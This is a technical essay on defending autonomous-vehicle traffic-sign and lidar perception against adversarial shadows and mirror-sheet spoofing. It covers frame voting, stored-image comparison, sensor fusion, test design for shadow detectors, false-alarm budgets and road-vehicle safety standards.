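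A shadow cast by cardboard is as likely to pass the test as one cast by a branch, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them. A failure suggests that the dark patch is not an ordinary shadow in sunlight, but it doesn't show whether the classifier has misread the sign.

The cardboard is better evidence than its shadow. To cast a crisp-edged shadow on a sign, an attacker has to place the cardboard fairly close to it, where a camera some distance away has a good chance of seeing it. A board on a pole in front of a sign is more unusual than a shadow on the sign, and an earlier image of the same place could show whether the board is new.

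## Comparing with earlier images, later frames and other sensors

An earlier photograph of a sign can show whether a nearby board is new. It also shows the sign without today's shadow, so the classifier can classify the sign from that photograph too. Any extra observation can help in this way, as long as the shadow doesn't also mislead the classifier in that observation.

### Photographs from earlier years

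*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* describes a defence based on this idea. The car uses its position to fetch three past Google Street View images of the sign ahead. The classifier labels these and the current image, and the most common label becomes the final result.

The researchers tested five US signs: stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn right. The LISA network correctly read all 15 past images, which dated from 2016 to 2022, with confidence between 68% and 95%. It misread all five current images after the researchers added digital shadows, with confidence between 78% and 94%, so confidence alone would not have exposed the errors. The vote corrected all five. A network retrained on shaded signs got only the stop and yield signs right.

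The result provides little evidence about shadows, because the current image cannot change the outcome when three past images agree. The vote would have been the same if a sticker or snow had covered the sign. The test mainly shows that the network could recognize the signs in 15 clear photographs, and Street View images usually come from sunny days. The automatic download also often returned images with too little detail, so some signs needed manual screenshots, which a car can't take.

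The vote fails when the sign has changed. If a road authority lowers a limit from 50 to 30, the readings from three old photographs outnumber the reading from the new sign, and the car keeps to 50. A new sign has no past images, and a sign that has been moved may have none at its new position. The researchers suggest a warning when there are too few past images or when the past and current readings differ, and they accept that a difference may not mean an attack.

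A mismatch between a sign's current reading and the reading from stored photographs doesn't identify an attack, because it usually has another cause. Suppose 1% of signs have changed since the last photograph and the classifier misreads 0.5% of current images (both figures are illustrative). Among 100,000 signs, the old and new readings then differ about 995 times because the sign has changed and about 495 times because the classifier is wrong. If the stored photographs outvoted the current image, the result would be wrong in the two thirds of these cases where the sign has changed. If one sign in a million carried an attacker's shadow, an attack would explain about one disagreement in 15,000. Stored photographs can still reduce the harm of a misreading.

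Later work includes *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), which was funded by the same grant and is about another attack on signs, and *AD²* (2026), which compares images from live cameras and successive moments instead of stored photographs.

### Ten frames are not ten independent readings

A moving camera photographs the sign from many distances and angles, which helps with disturbances that move relative to the sign. Glare moves across the sign as the angle changes, a leaf hanging between the car and the sign shifts against it, and dirt on the lens stays in one place in the picture while the sign moves. A shadow, however, stays on almost the same part of the sign for the whole approach. In the 3.6 seconds a car at 50 km/h takes to cover 50 m, the shadow of a board 2 m from the sign moves roughly a millimetre.

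Suppose that a classifier misreads 20% of frames, always as the same wrong sign, and that the car takes a majority vote over ten frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly n wrong frames is

P(n) = C(10, n) × 0.2ⁿ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ

where C(10, n) is the number of ways to choose n frames out of ten. The vote is wrong when n is six or more. If the errors are fully correlated, a shadow misleads the classifier in all ten frames or in none.

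| | Independent errors | Fully correlated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frames misread | 20% | 20% |
| Approaches on which the vote is wrong | 0.6% | 20% |
| Approaches that end in a tie | 2.6% | 0% |
| Approaches with all ten frames wrong | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| Approaches on which some frames disagree | 89% | 0% |

Voting across frames removes almost all independent errors but doesn't remove correlated ones. An attacker who searches for a shadow that works throughout the camera's approach is trying to produce correlated errors.

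Combining frames removes only some ordinary errors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier on ten-frame series from GTSRB with added rain, darkness, haze, dirt, blur and similar disturbances, though not shadows. The classifier misread 7.89% of single frames. Voting over the frames seen so far lowered the average error to 5.57%. By the tenth frame the error was 3.69%, partly because the sign grows larger in the picture. If errors had occurred independently at the average single-frame rate, the ten-frame vote would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time.

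Correlation between frames also distorts confidence estimates. A simple rule multiplies the frames' probabilities of error, so ten agreeing frames with a 10% risk each appear to have a combined risk of one in ten billion. Groß and colleagues found this rule highly overconfident. Their method learns to estimate a series' reliability from separate data, using features such as the share of frames that agree and the number of different answers. It worked well on the disturbances they tested, but it treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so it might estimate a low risk when a shadow causes the same error in all ten frames.

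Monitors that look for inconsistency have the same weakness. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes one that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing between frames. *AD²* trains a detector on overlapping cameras and successive time steps, because adversarial changes often disturb the agreement between them. But two cameras on the same car photograph the same shadow. PercepGuard, one of the defences listed in *FlyTrap* (2025), uses the shape and movement of the box around an object to detect a wrong label. This can't distinguish a "speed limit 25" sign from a "speed limit 35" sign, since both have the same shape and stand still. *FlyTrap* itself describes an attack on cameras that follow a target, with consistency across frames as a design goal.

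Attackers who use flickering light have to actively maintain this consistency. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) lit signs with an LED that flickered too fast for people to see but left coloured stripes in the camera's image. They had to track the car and keep adjusting the LED's timing to hold the stripes in place on the sign, whereas a shadow cast by cardboard in sunlight needs no such adjustment. The classifier then gave a stable wrong answer in up to 94% of frames. Without that stability, they argue, an anomaly detector could flag the problem and hand control to the driver or stop the car safely.

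Some cars on sale seem to remember a sign after only a short look. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed signs to four recent models for one or three seconds, hid the signs for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. Suppose that an approach gives such a car m separate chances to store a reading, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

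chance of storing a false sign at least once = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

chance of never storing the real sign = xᵐ

Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects in at least one of m frames, and an attack fools each frame with probability x. The car then remembers a false sign if the attack works in any frame, but misses a real one only if the attack works in every frame. With x = 50%, m = 5 and independent errors, those chances are 97% and 3%, so the memory makes it easier to plant a false sign and harder to hide a real one. If the errors are fully correlated, both chances are x and the memory makes no difference. A misleading shadow hides the real sign and plants a false one at the same time. The experiments don't show which reading a car keeps when its frames conflict, and they tested the cars only against patches meant to hide signs, not shadows.

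A reading from another car ten minutes later would be more useful than ten more frames from the first. In the simulation of the Sun's movement, the shadow misled the classifier for less than three minutes, so the second car would probably have read the sign correctly. Cars that shared their readings could detect such brief errors, but a tree's shadow can cause them too.

### What lidar and infrared can and cannot show

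Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. It supplies its own light, so a shadow on a sign barely affects it. Many lidars also record the strength of each return, which black paint or a dark sticker would often weaken. Camera-based shadow detectors often confuse dark paint with shadow, and lidar could help to distinguish them. It could also measure an object between the sign and the Sun, such as an attacker's board, if its beams reach that high.

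Lidar normally lacks the resolution to make the sign legible. If its beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.5° apart vertically, they land about 7 cm and 17 cm apart at a distance of 20 m. A sign 60 cm across then gets eight or nine columns and three or four rows of points, which is enough to locate the sign but not to tell a 2 from a 3.

A near-infrared camera that relies on sunlight helps little, because cardboard also blocks the Sun's infrared light. A car with its own infrared lamp could light the sign, and the reflective sheeting on most signs would send much of that light back. Numerals would show up only if their ink absorbs infrared, and red and white might look alike. A thermal camera records heat, so it might show a patch cooled by shade but show the numerals poorly. These expectations are based on how the sensors work, and an engineer would have to test them on shaded signs.

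Adding a separate infrared camera would be safer than removing the main camera's infrared filter. Without the filter, the main camera would be vulnerable to attacks with infrared light, including a laser version that Guo, Wu and colleagues mention.

### False shadows in lidar data

A lidar shadow is a gap in the returned points, not a dark patch. When a car blocks the laser, no points come back from the road behind it. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created such a gap without a car by laying a mirror sheet on the road to reflect the laser pulses away from the sensor (*Invisible but Detected*, USENIX Security 2025). Some object detectors reported a car above the empty sheet.

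The cause was the training data. In KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, annotators had marked cars even when other objects hid them completely. Of 28,242 boxes labelled as cars, 332 contained no lidar points and 2,820 contained at most ten. Detectors trained on these labels could learn to treat a gap as a sign of a car. The table gives the share of frames in which each of two such detectors reported a false car in outdoor tests, with 50 frames at each distance.

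| Distance to the mirror sheet | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The attack did not fool PointRCNN, a detector that processes points individually. It also did not fool versions of PointPillars trained on two datasets that label an object only if it has lidar points.

The defence, BBValidator, checks each reported car in three steps:

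1. Raise the bottom of the box around the car slightly, to exclude points from the road.
2. Count the lidar points left inside the box.
3. Reject the car if the count is below a threshold.

With the bottom raised by 5 cm and a threshold of at least eight points, it removed the false car from all 111 attacked frames. On ordinary KITTI scenes, the detector's average precision, a combined score for missed and false detections, stayed within about 0.02 of its original 77.29.

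The check works because a visible car returns points and the false one does not. A similar count can't distinguish a board's shadow on a sign from a branch's shadow. BBValidator also doesn't show whether an attacker caused the false car, since glass or a puddle might produce the same lack of points. Rejecting the false car would still be right in those cases.

Comparing frames over time might not have helped. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a 98% success rate at detecting false vehicles but leaves attacks that persist over continuous frames to future work. A mirror sheet lies still, so the gap it causes can also persist across frames.

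Adding a camera did not remove the false car either. Kobayashi and colleagues combined PointPillars with an image-based detector and accepted an object if either one detected it, so the false car was accepted from the lidar data alone. Adding BBValidator on the lidar side removed it. Higher thresholds sometimes made the lidar side miss real cars, but the image-based detector still found them. Requiring both detectors to find an object would have removed the false car without BBValidator, but it would also have dropped those real cars.

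### Maps and disagreements

Shadows don't affect a map that lists the type and position of each sign. But Guo, Wu and colleagues point out that detailed maps are expensive to build and update, may not cover rural areas, and can miss temporary signs at roadworks or special events. A map can also lead to errors if the car has its own position wrong. When the camera's reading differs from the map, the map may prevent a dangerous misreading, but it can't show whether an attacker caused the difference.

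A second source protects the car only if the software compares it with the first. Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, uses its telephoto camera for traffic lights by default and keeps the wide-angle camera as a backup. Guo, Wu and colleagues note that an attacker can therefore concentrate on the main camera.

A disagreement between sources rarely shows which one is wrong, so the car should respond according to how much harm each possible mistake could do. The responses below are untested suggestions.

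| Disagreement | Ordinary explanations | Cautious response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The camera reads 35, but the map or stored photographs show 25 | The limit has changed, or the classifier has misread the sign | Keep to 25 and report the location |
| The camera reads "merge", but the map lists a stop sign | A crew has replaced the sign, or the classifier has misread it | Slow down, look for a stop line and crossing traffic, and prepare to stop |
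| Frames from one approach differ | The sign is small, blurred or partly hidden | Keep the current speed or the lower limit until closer frames agree |
| The camera shows a dark patch, but the lidar return is normal | Any shadow, or dark paint that reflects infrared | Give the camera less weight and consult the map |
| The lidar reports a car, but the camera sees none | A gap in the lidar points, or poor light for the camera | Ease off while counting the points inside the box |

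The lower limit isn't always safer. If the car misreads a sign as 30 on a motorway where the map lists 120, braking hard could cause a rear-end collision. The car should slow gradually, monitor surrounding traffic, and prompt a supervising driver to confirm the limit if there is time.

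## Testing a shadow check

Slowing down or consulting a map helps only if the alarms behind it are usually worth acting on. Nobody appears to have measured this with matched shadows on traffic signs, so the test below is a proposal that borrows from tests of other detectors. It has five steps:

1. Photograph real shadows on signs, including some that someone chose to fool the classifier.
2. Match the chosen and unchosen shadows on darkness, size and edge softness.
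3. Divide the photographs by scene into sets for building the check, setting its threshold and testing it.
4. Fix the threshold.
5. Measure how often the check flags each group of shadows in the test set.

### Four groups of photographs

The test needs shadows chosen to mislead the classifier and ordinary shadows, with each group including some that mislead it and some that don't. It also needs a photograph of each sign in full sun. If the classifier misclassifies the sign in that photograph too, the shadow did not cause the error.

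An engineer can take many of these photographs on a closed site with one piece of cardboard. The engineer first puts it where a search predicts that its shadow will cause a misreading. As the Sun moves, the shadow drifts away from that position, which provides deliberate shadows that cause no misreading. The engineer then moves the cardboard to random positions. These shadows are incidental because nobody chose them for their effect. The test also needs signs under real trees, poles and buildings, because randomly placed cardboard doesn't show how often ordinary shade sets off the check.

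Ordinary shadows that happen to mislead the classifier take the most work to collect. If 1% of ordinary shadows do this, finding 100 of them means testing about 10,000. They are still worth collecting, because a careful attacker who imitates ordinary shade would choose from this same group. The share of them that the check flags is therefore also its detection rate against that attacker.

The table gives invented results for three checks to show why all four groups are necessary.

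| What sets off the check | Chosen, harmful | Chosen, harmless | Unchosen, harmful | Unchosen, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any shadow | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A trace of how the researchers made the chosen shadows | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A misreading | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

If the engineer tested the checks only on successful attacks and unshaded signs, all three could catch 90% of attacks with few false alarms. The shape-counting test in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* had this limitation because its clean group consisted of unaltered signs.

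Some tests include no clean images. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) criticises the evaluation of AmI, a 2018 detector, because the test set contained only adversarial examples. A detector that flagged every image would have scored 100%. The paper calls for tests that count both missed attacks and false alarms.

### Matching, splitting and setting the threshold

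If the same cardboard stays at the same distance from the same sign, shadows cast within a few minutes of each other have nearly the same darkness and edge softness. The engineer still has to compare how much of the sign each one covers. For tree shadows, the engineer has to find one similar to each adversarial shadow. Reasonable limits on the differences within each pair might be 3 percentage points for the share of light left, 5 points for the share of the sign covered, and 1 cm for the width of the penumbra. Position should stay unmatched, because the attacker chooses it and a check that uses the classifier's output can legitimately rely on it.

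All photographs of one sign have to go into the same set, either training or testing. If a program assigned GTSRB's frames at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing, the chance that all 30 frames of a sign landed in training would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Nearly every sign would appear in both sets, and the check could score well by memorizing signs and their backgrounds.

The engineer also needs separate images for setting the check's threshold. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes a detector for adversarial images, divides its labelled training images into four parts (20%, 50%, 15% and 15%) and keeps the official test set for the final evaluation. Its split balances the object classes. For traffic signs, the engineer would also have to keep all images of a scene in the same part.

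A small threshold set gives an unreliable threshold. Suppose the engineer has 500 ordinary shaded scenes and sets the threshold so that the check flags the five with the highest scores. The intended false alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The engineer should measure the false alarm rate again on the test set without changing the threshold, even if the result is disappointing.

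The number of scenes also limits what the final comparison can show. With 100 scenes in each group and a check that flags about half of them, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between two groups. Taking more frames of the same scenes hardly reduces this gap.

### Signs that were too dark to include

The best-known shadow tests leave out many of the dark signs on which it is most important to test a check. Zhong and colleagues removed every image in which the sign's mean lightness was below 120 on the 8-bit scale, and Wang and colleagues reused Zhong's code and rule.

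A sign that lies wholly in an average shadow cannot pass this cut. Even pure white, with a value of 255, drops to about 110 at k = 0.43. Partly shaded signs can pass if the shadow is small enough. If the shadow covers a share f of the sign and falls evenly on light and dark paint,

mean lightness = lit mean × (1 − 0.57 × f)

A sign with a mean of 180 in full sun drops out once the shadow covers more than about 58% of it, and a sign with a mean of 150 drops out above about 35%.

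Removing dark images made sense for measuring an attack, since an added shadow changes little on a sign that is already dark. But the 99% clean accuracy was therefore measured on fairly well-lit signs. The same test images cannot show how often heavy natural shade causes the classifier to misread a sign, or whether retraining helps. Zhong and colleagues do not say how many images they removed.

An engineer could recover the discarded images and separate the signs in shade from those photographed at night or underexposed. That would give a first set of real shadows that nobody chose, from the same cameras and countries as the standard tests. Most of the images would lack a matching photograph in full sun, so the engineer could use them to help measure false alarms but not always to show that a shadow caused an error.

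### How drawn shadows can flatter a check

Drawing shadows in software is much easier than casting them, but lowering L inside a polygon leaves traces that no real shadow has. The following calculation comes from the CIELAB formulas and is not a published measurement.

With k = 0.43, a drawn shadow leaves 14% of the light on a paint with a lightness of 80 but 21% on a paint with a lightness of 40. A real shadow that dims every paint evenly would leave the same percentage on both. The table compares the two kinds of shadow for typical sign paints.

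| | Full sun | Even dimming to 14% | Drawn shadow, k = 0.43 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightness of white paint | 90 | 39 | 39 |
| Lightness of red paint | 45 | 16 | 19 |
| Lightness of black paint | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Red paint's a value (green to red) | 60 | 31 | 60 |
| Light from white paint relative to black | 26 to 1 | 26 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The drawn shadow makes black paint too pale for its surroundings and red paint too vivid. Uniform dimming multiplies the colour values a and b by the cube root of the fraction of light that remains. Here that fraction is 0.14, and its cube root is about 0.52, so colour differences should shrink to about half their original size.

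The ratios of 0.99 and 0.90 that Zhong and colleagues measured for A and B don't rule this out, because the 8-bit offset could have raised them towards 1. For example, the offset would raise the red paint's ratio from 0.52 to 0.85.

A check trained on drawn attacks and photographs of real shade could learn to detect the drawn shadows' overly vivid red, just as it could learn to detect their lack of skylight's blue tint. It could then miss shadows cast by real cardboard.

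Edges can also reveal that a shadow was drawn. *AeroDeshadow* (2026), a study of shadows in aerial images, compared brightness across the edges of synthetic shadows made by several methods. One method blurred the edge, but the brightness still changed in steps, whereas the edge of a real shadow fades gradually. Blurring the edge of a polygon drawn on a traffic sign may therefore not make it look like a real shadow.

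The outline of the sign is another source of error. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* notes that each Street View image needs its own mask, because the camera's angle changes the sign's apparent shape. A mask that is slightly too small would leave a thin lit rim around the shaded part.

A simple control exposes most of these problems. The engineer uses the same program to draw shadows at random positions, then runs the check on them. If the check flags these harmless shadows as often as the adversarial ones, it is detecting shadows in general or traces of the drawing program, and its score doesn't measure how well it detects attacks.

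Rendering the whole scene avoids the colour error, since the software calculates how light reaches the sign. Sielemann and colleagues used 327 measured lighting environments, and an engineer could render each scene with a tree, with cardboard and with neither. But they warn that synthetic images have to meet much higher demands for testing than for training. Training images only need to help the classifier learn something that carries over to real signs, while results on test images have to predict how well it will do on those signs. The researchers' scenes also contain only one kind of shadow-casting object, and they recommend adding more. An engineer would still need a set of real photographs to check whether the rendered results can be trusted.

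### Shadows combined with other disturbances

Real signs can be shaded, dirty and badly exposed at once. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) shows how much a combination of problems can matter. Kumar and Agarwal put ten printed-style patches on everyday photographs and added three kinds of camera-like noise. The patches were designed to fool other networks, not the two in this table.

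| | No patch or noise | Patch alone | Patch and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, correct answers | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5–19.7% |
| ResNet-50, attack success | n/a | 7.0% | 27.7–30.3% |
| ViT-B/16, correct answers | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8–68.2% |
| ViT-B/16, attack success | n/a | 0.7% | 4.1–5.7% |

The patch cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 22 points but had a success rate of 7%, so attack success here must mean something narrower than any wrong answer. It probably means that the network gave the answer the patch was designed to produce.

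The accuracy figures have no column for noise without a patch, so they don't show how much of the extra drop in accuracy comes from the noise alone. A shadow test should include the equivalent case. To test the effect of dirt, for example, the engineer would photograph clean and dirty signs, each with and without the shadow.

Kumar and Agarwal also trained detectors on images without noise and added noise only for the test. On patches from the training set, their best detector was about 99% accurate. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one image set and 76.9% on the other. Adding noise lowered both averages by another 5 to 6 points. They warn that the near-perfect scores could create a false sense of security.

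The equivalent for shadows would be to train a check on triangular shadows cast by cardboard, then test it on shadows of other shapes, cast by other materials and from other distances. A good score against one attack is little evidence that the check will detect the next. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude from their survey that defences are often robust only to particular types of attack and that none covers them all.

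### Attacks that take the check into account

A fixed set of attack photographs shows how a check performs against people who don't know it exists. To also test it against attackers who adapt to the check, *Learning to Verify* recommends attacking each detector directly, confirming that the attacks stay within the allowed limits, and reporting how often they succeed. *GraphRectify* does this in its final evaluation, using attacks designed to mislead the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

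In an adaptive test of a shadow check, an attack succeeds only if the classifier misclassifies the sign and the check does not flag the shadow. The test should limit the attacker to shadows that someone could cast, with a realistic darkness, edge and size.

The result can be far worse than on the fixed test. Suppose a check flags 90% of harmful shadows, and a sign has ten harmful shadow positions. If the check misses each position independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The misses might not be independent in practice, so the engineer has to run the search.

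A failed search for adversarial shadows doesn't prove that the check works, because the search may be weak. The usual search doesn't use gradients, so hiding them can't block it, but it can still stop too early. The engineer can switch the check off and confirm that the search succeeds at its usual rate, then switch the check back on and see whether more queries or restarts find new failures. The engineer should report the number of queries and compare the result with that of random shadows.

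### Scoring the check together with the car's response

A check prevents an error only if, when it flags a shadow, the car does something better than trust the classifier. The engineer therefore has to score the classifier, the check and the fallback action together.

In a hypothetical test, the classifier misreads 100 of 10,000 shaded signs. A check catches 80 of the misreadings, and the car responds to each alarm by using a map that is right 95% of the time. The table compares two false alarm rates. The higher one, 19%, comes from the single-image detector described earlier that caught 80% of physically attacked signs.

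| Errors per 10,000 shaded signs | No check | 1% false alarms | 19% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The check misses a misreading | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| The check catches a misreading, but the map is wrong | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The check flags a correct reading, and the map is wrong | 0 | 5 | 94 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 118 |

With a 19% false alarm rate, the car makes more errors than it would without a check. The break-even rate in this example is about 15%, and would be lower with a less reliable map.

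Other parts of the system can also reduce the harm. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, tracking lane lines over time stopped the system from accepting 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes it would otherwise have accepted. A test of single images would have missed this benefit. Roughly a third or more of the false lanes still got through, which a test of tracking alone would not have shown. Image filters such as blurring and JPEG compression gave limited protection.

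### A false-alarm budget

A percentage doesn't show how often false alarms would interrupt a drive. If a car passes 200 shaded signs an hour, a check with a 1% false alarm rate produces two false alarms an hour, or about 730 a year for someone who drives an hour a day.

It is better to start with a tolerable number of alarms and work backwards. The last column of the table uses the standard statistical rule that if a check raises no false alarms in n independent scenes, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

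| False alarm rate | False alarms at 200 shaded signs an hour | Scenes without a false alarm needed to support the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 an hour | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 every 5 hours | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 every 50 hours | 30,000 |
| 0.005% | 1 every 100 hours | 60,000 |

The false alarm budget has to be set per sign, not per frame. Suppose a check has a 1% false alarm rate per frame, looks at 30 frames of each sign and sounds an alarm if any frame fails. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm rises to 26% per sign, and a car that passes 200 signs an hour would have 52 false alarms in that time.

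How many alarms are tolerable depends on what each alarm triggers. Two silent map look-ups an hour would bother nobody, but two sudden requests an hour for the driver to take over would probably lead people to ignore the warning or switch it off.

When a branch's shadow misleads the classifier, an alarm about it counts against the false-alarm budget only if the check is meant to find attackers.

### What road-vehicle standards require

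The closest standard is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle, including behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a system that recognises road signs. Engineers have to give each test case pass/fail criteria and report the conditions in which the system falls short. They have to test AI components that can run alone, then the integrated AI system, and then confirm that the safety requirements hold within the larger vehicle system. These requirements fit a shadow check well. Hawkins also describes a step that rejects unsuitable images, for example those with low light or noise, and can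 trigger a safe state in the vehicle.

His example requires the system to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m. If an engineer averages the results over all signs, a system could miss every frame of one stop sign in 20 and still pass, provided it detected the others perfectly. Persistent shadows cause this kind of error, so the target should also apply to each individual approach to a sign.

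The conditions in the example are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The list is deliberately simplified and has no entry for cast shadows. Neither ambient light nor obscuration covers them, because a shadow can darken half a sign without darkening the whole scene or hiding any of the sign. An engineer would need to add the shadow's position, darkness, size and edge softness.

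Hawkins recommends that people who did not develop the system create the verification data, and that the data include extreme and combined conditions, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The use case covers weaknesses in the AI component and does not discuss deliberate attacks.

UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cyber security, which its text on EUR-Lex defines as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It is unclear whether using a piece of cardboard to cast an adversarial shadow counts as such a threat. The attacker doesn't tamper with any electronics, but does exploit the software that interprets the camera's image.

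The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes approval under the regulation as an audit. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. The audit examines how a company handles risks, and the document gives no detection or false alarm rate that a product must achieve, so a manufacturer that treats adversarial shadows as a security risk would have to set its own limits and justify them with test results.
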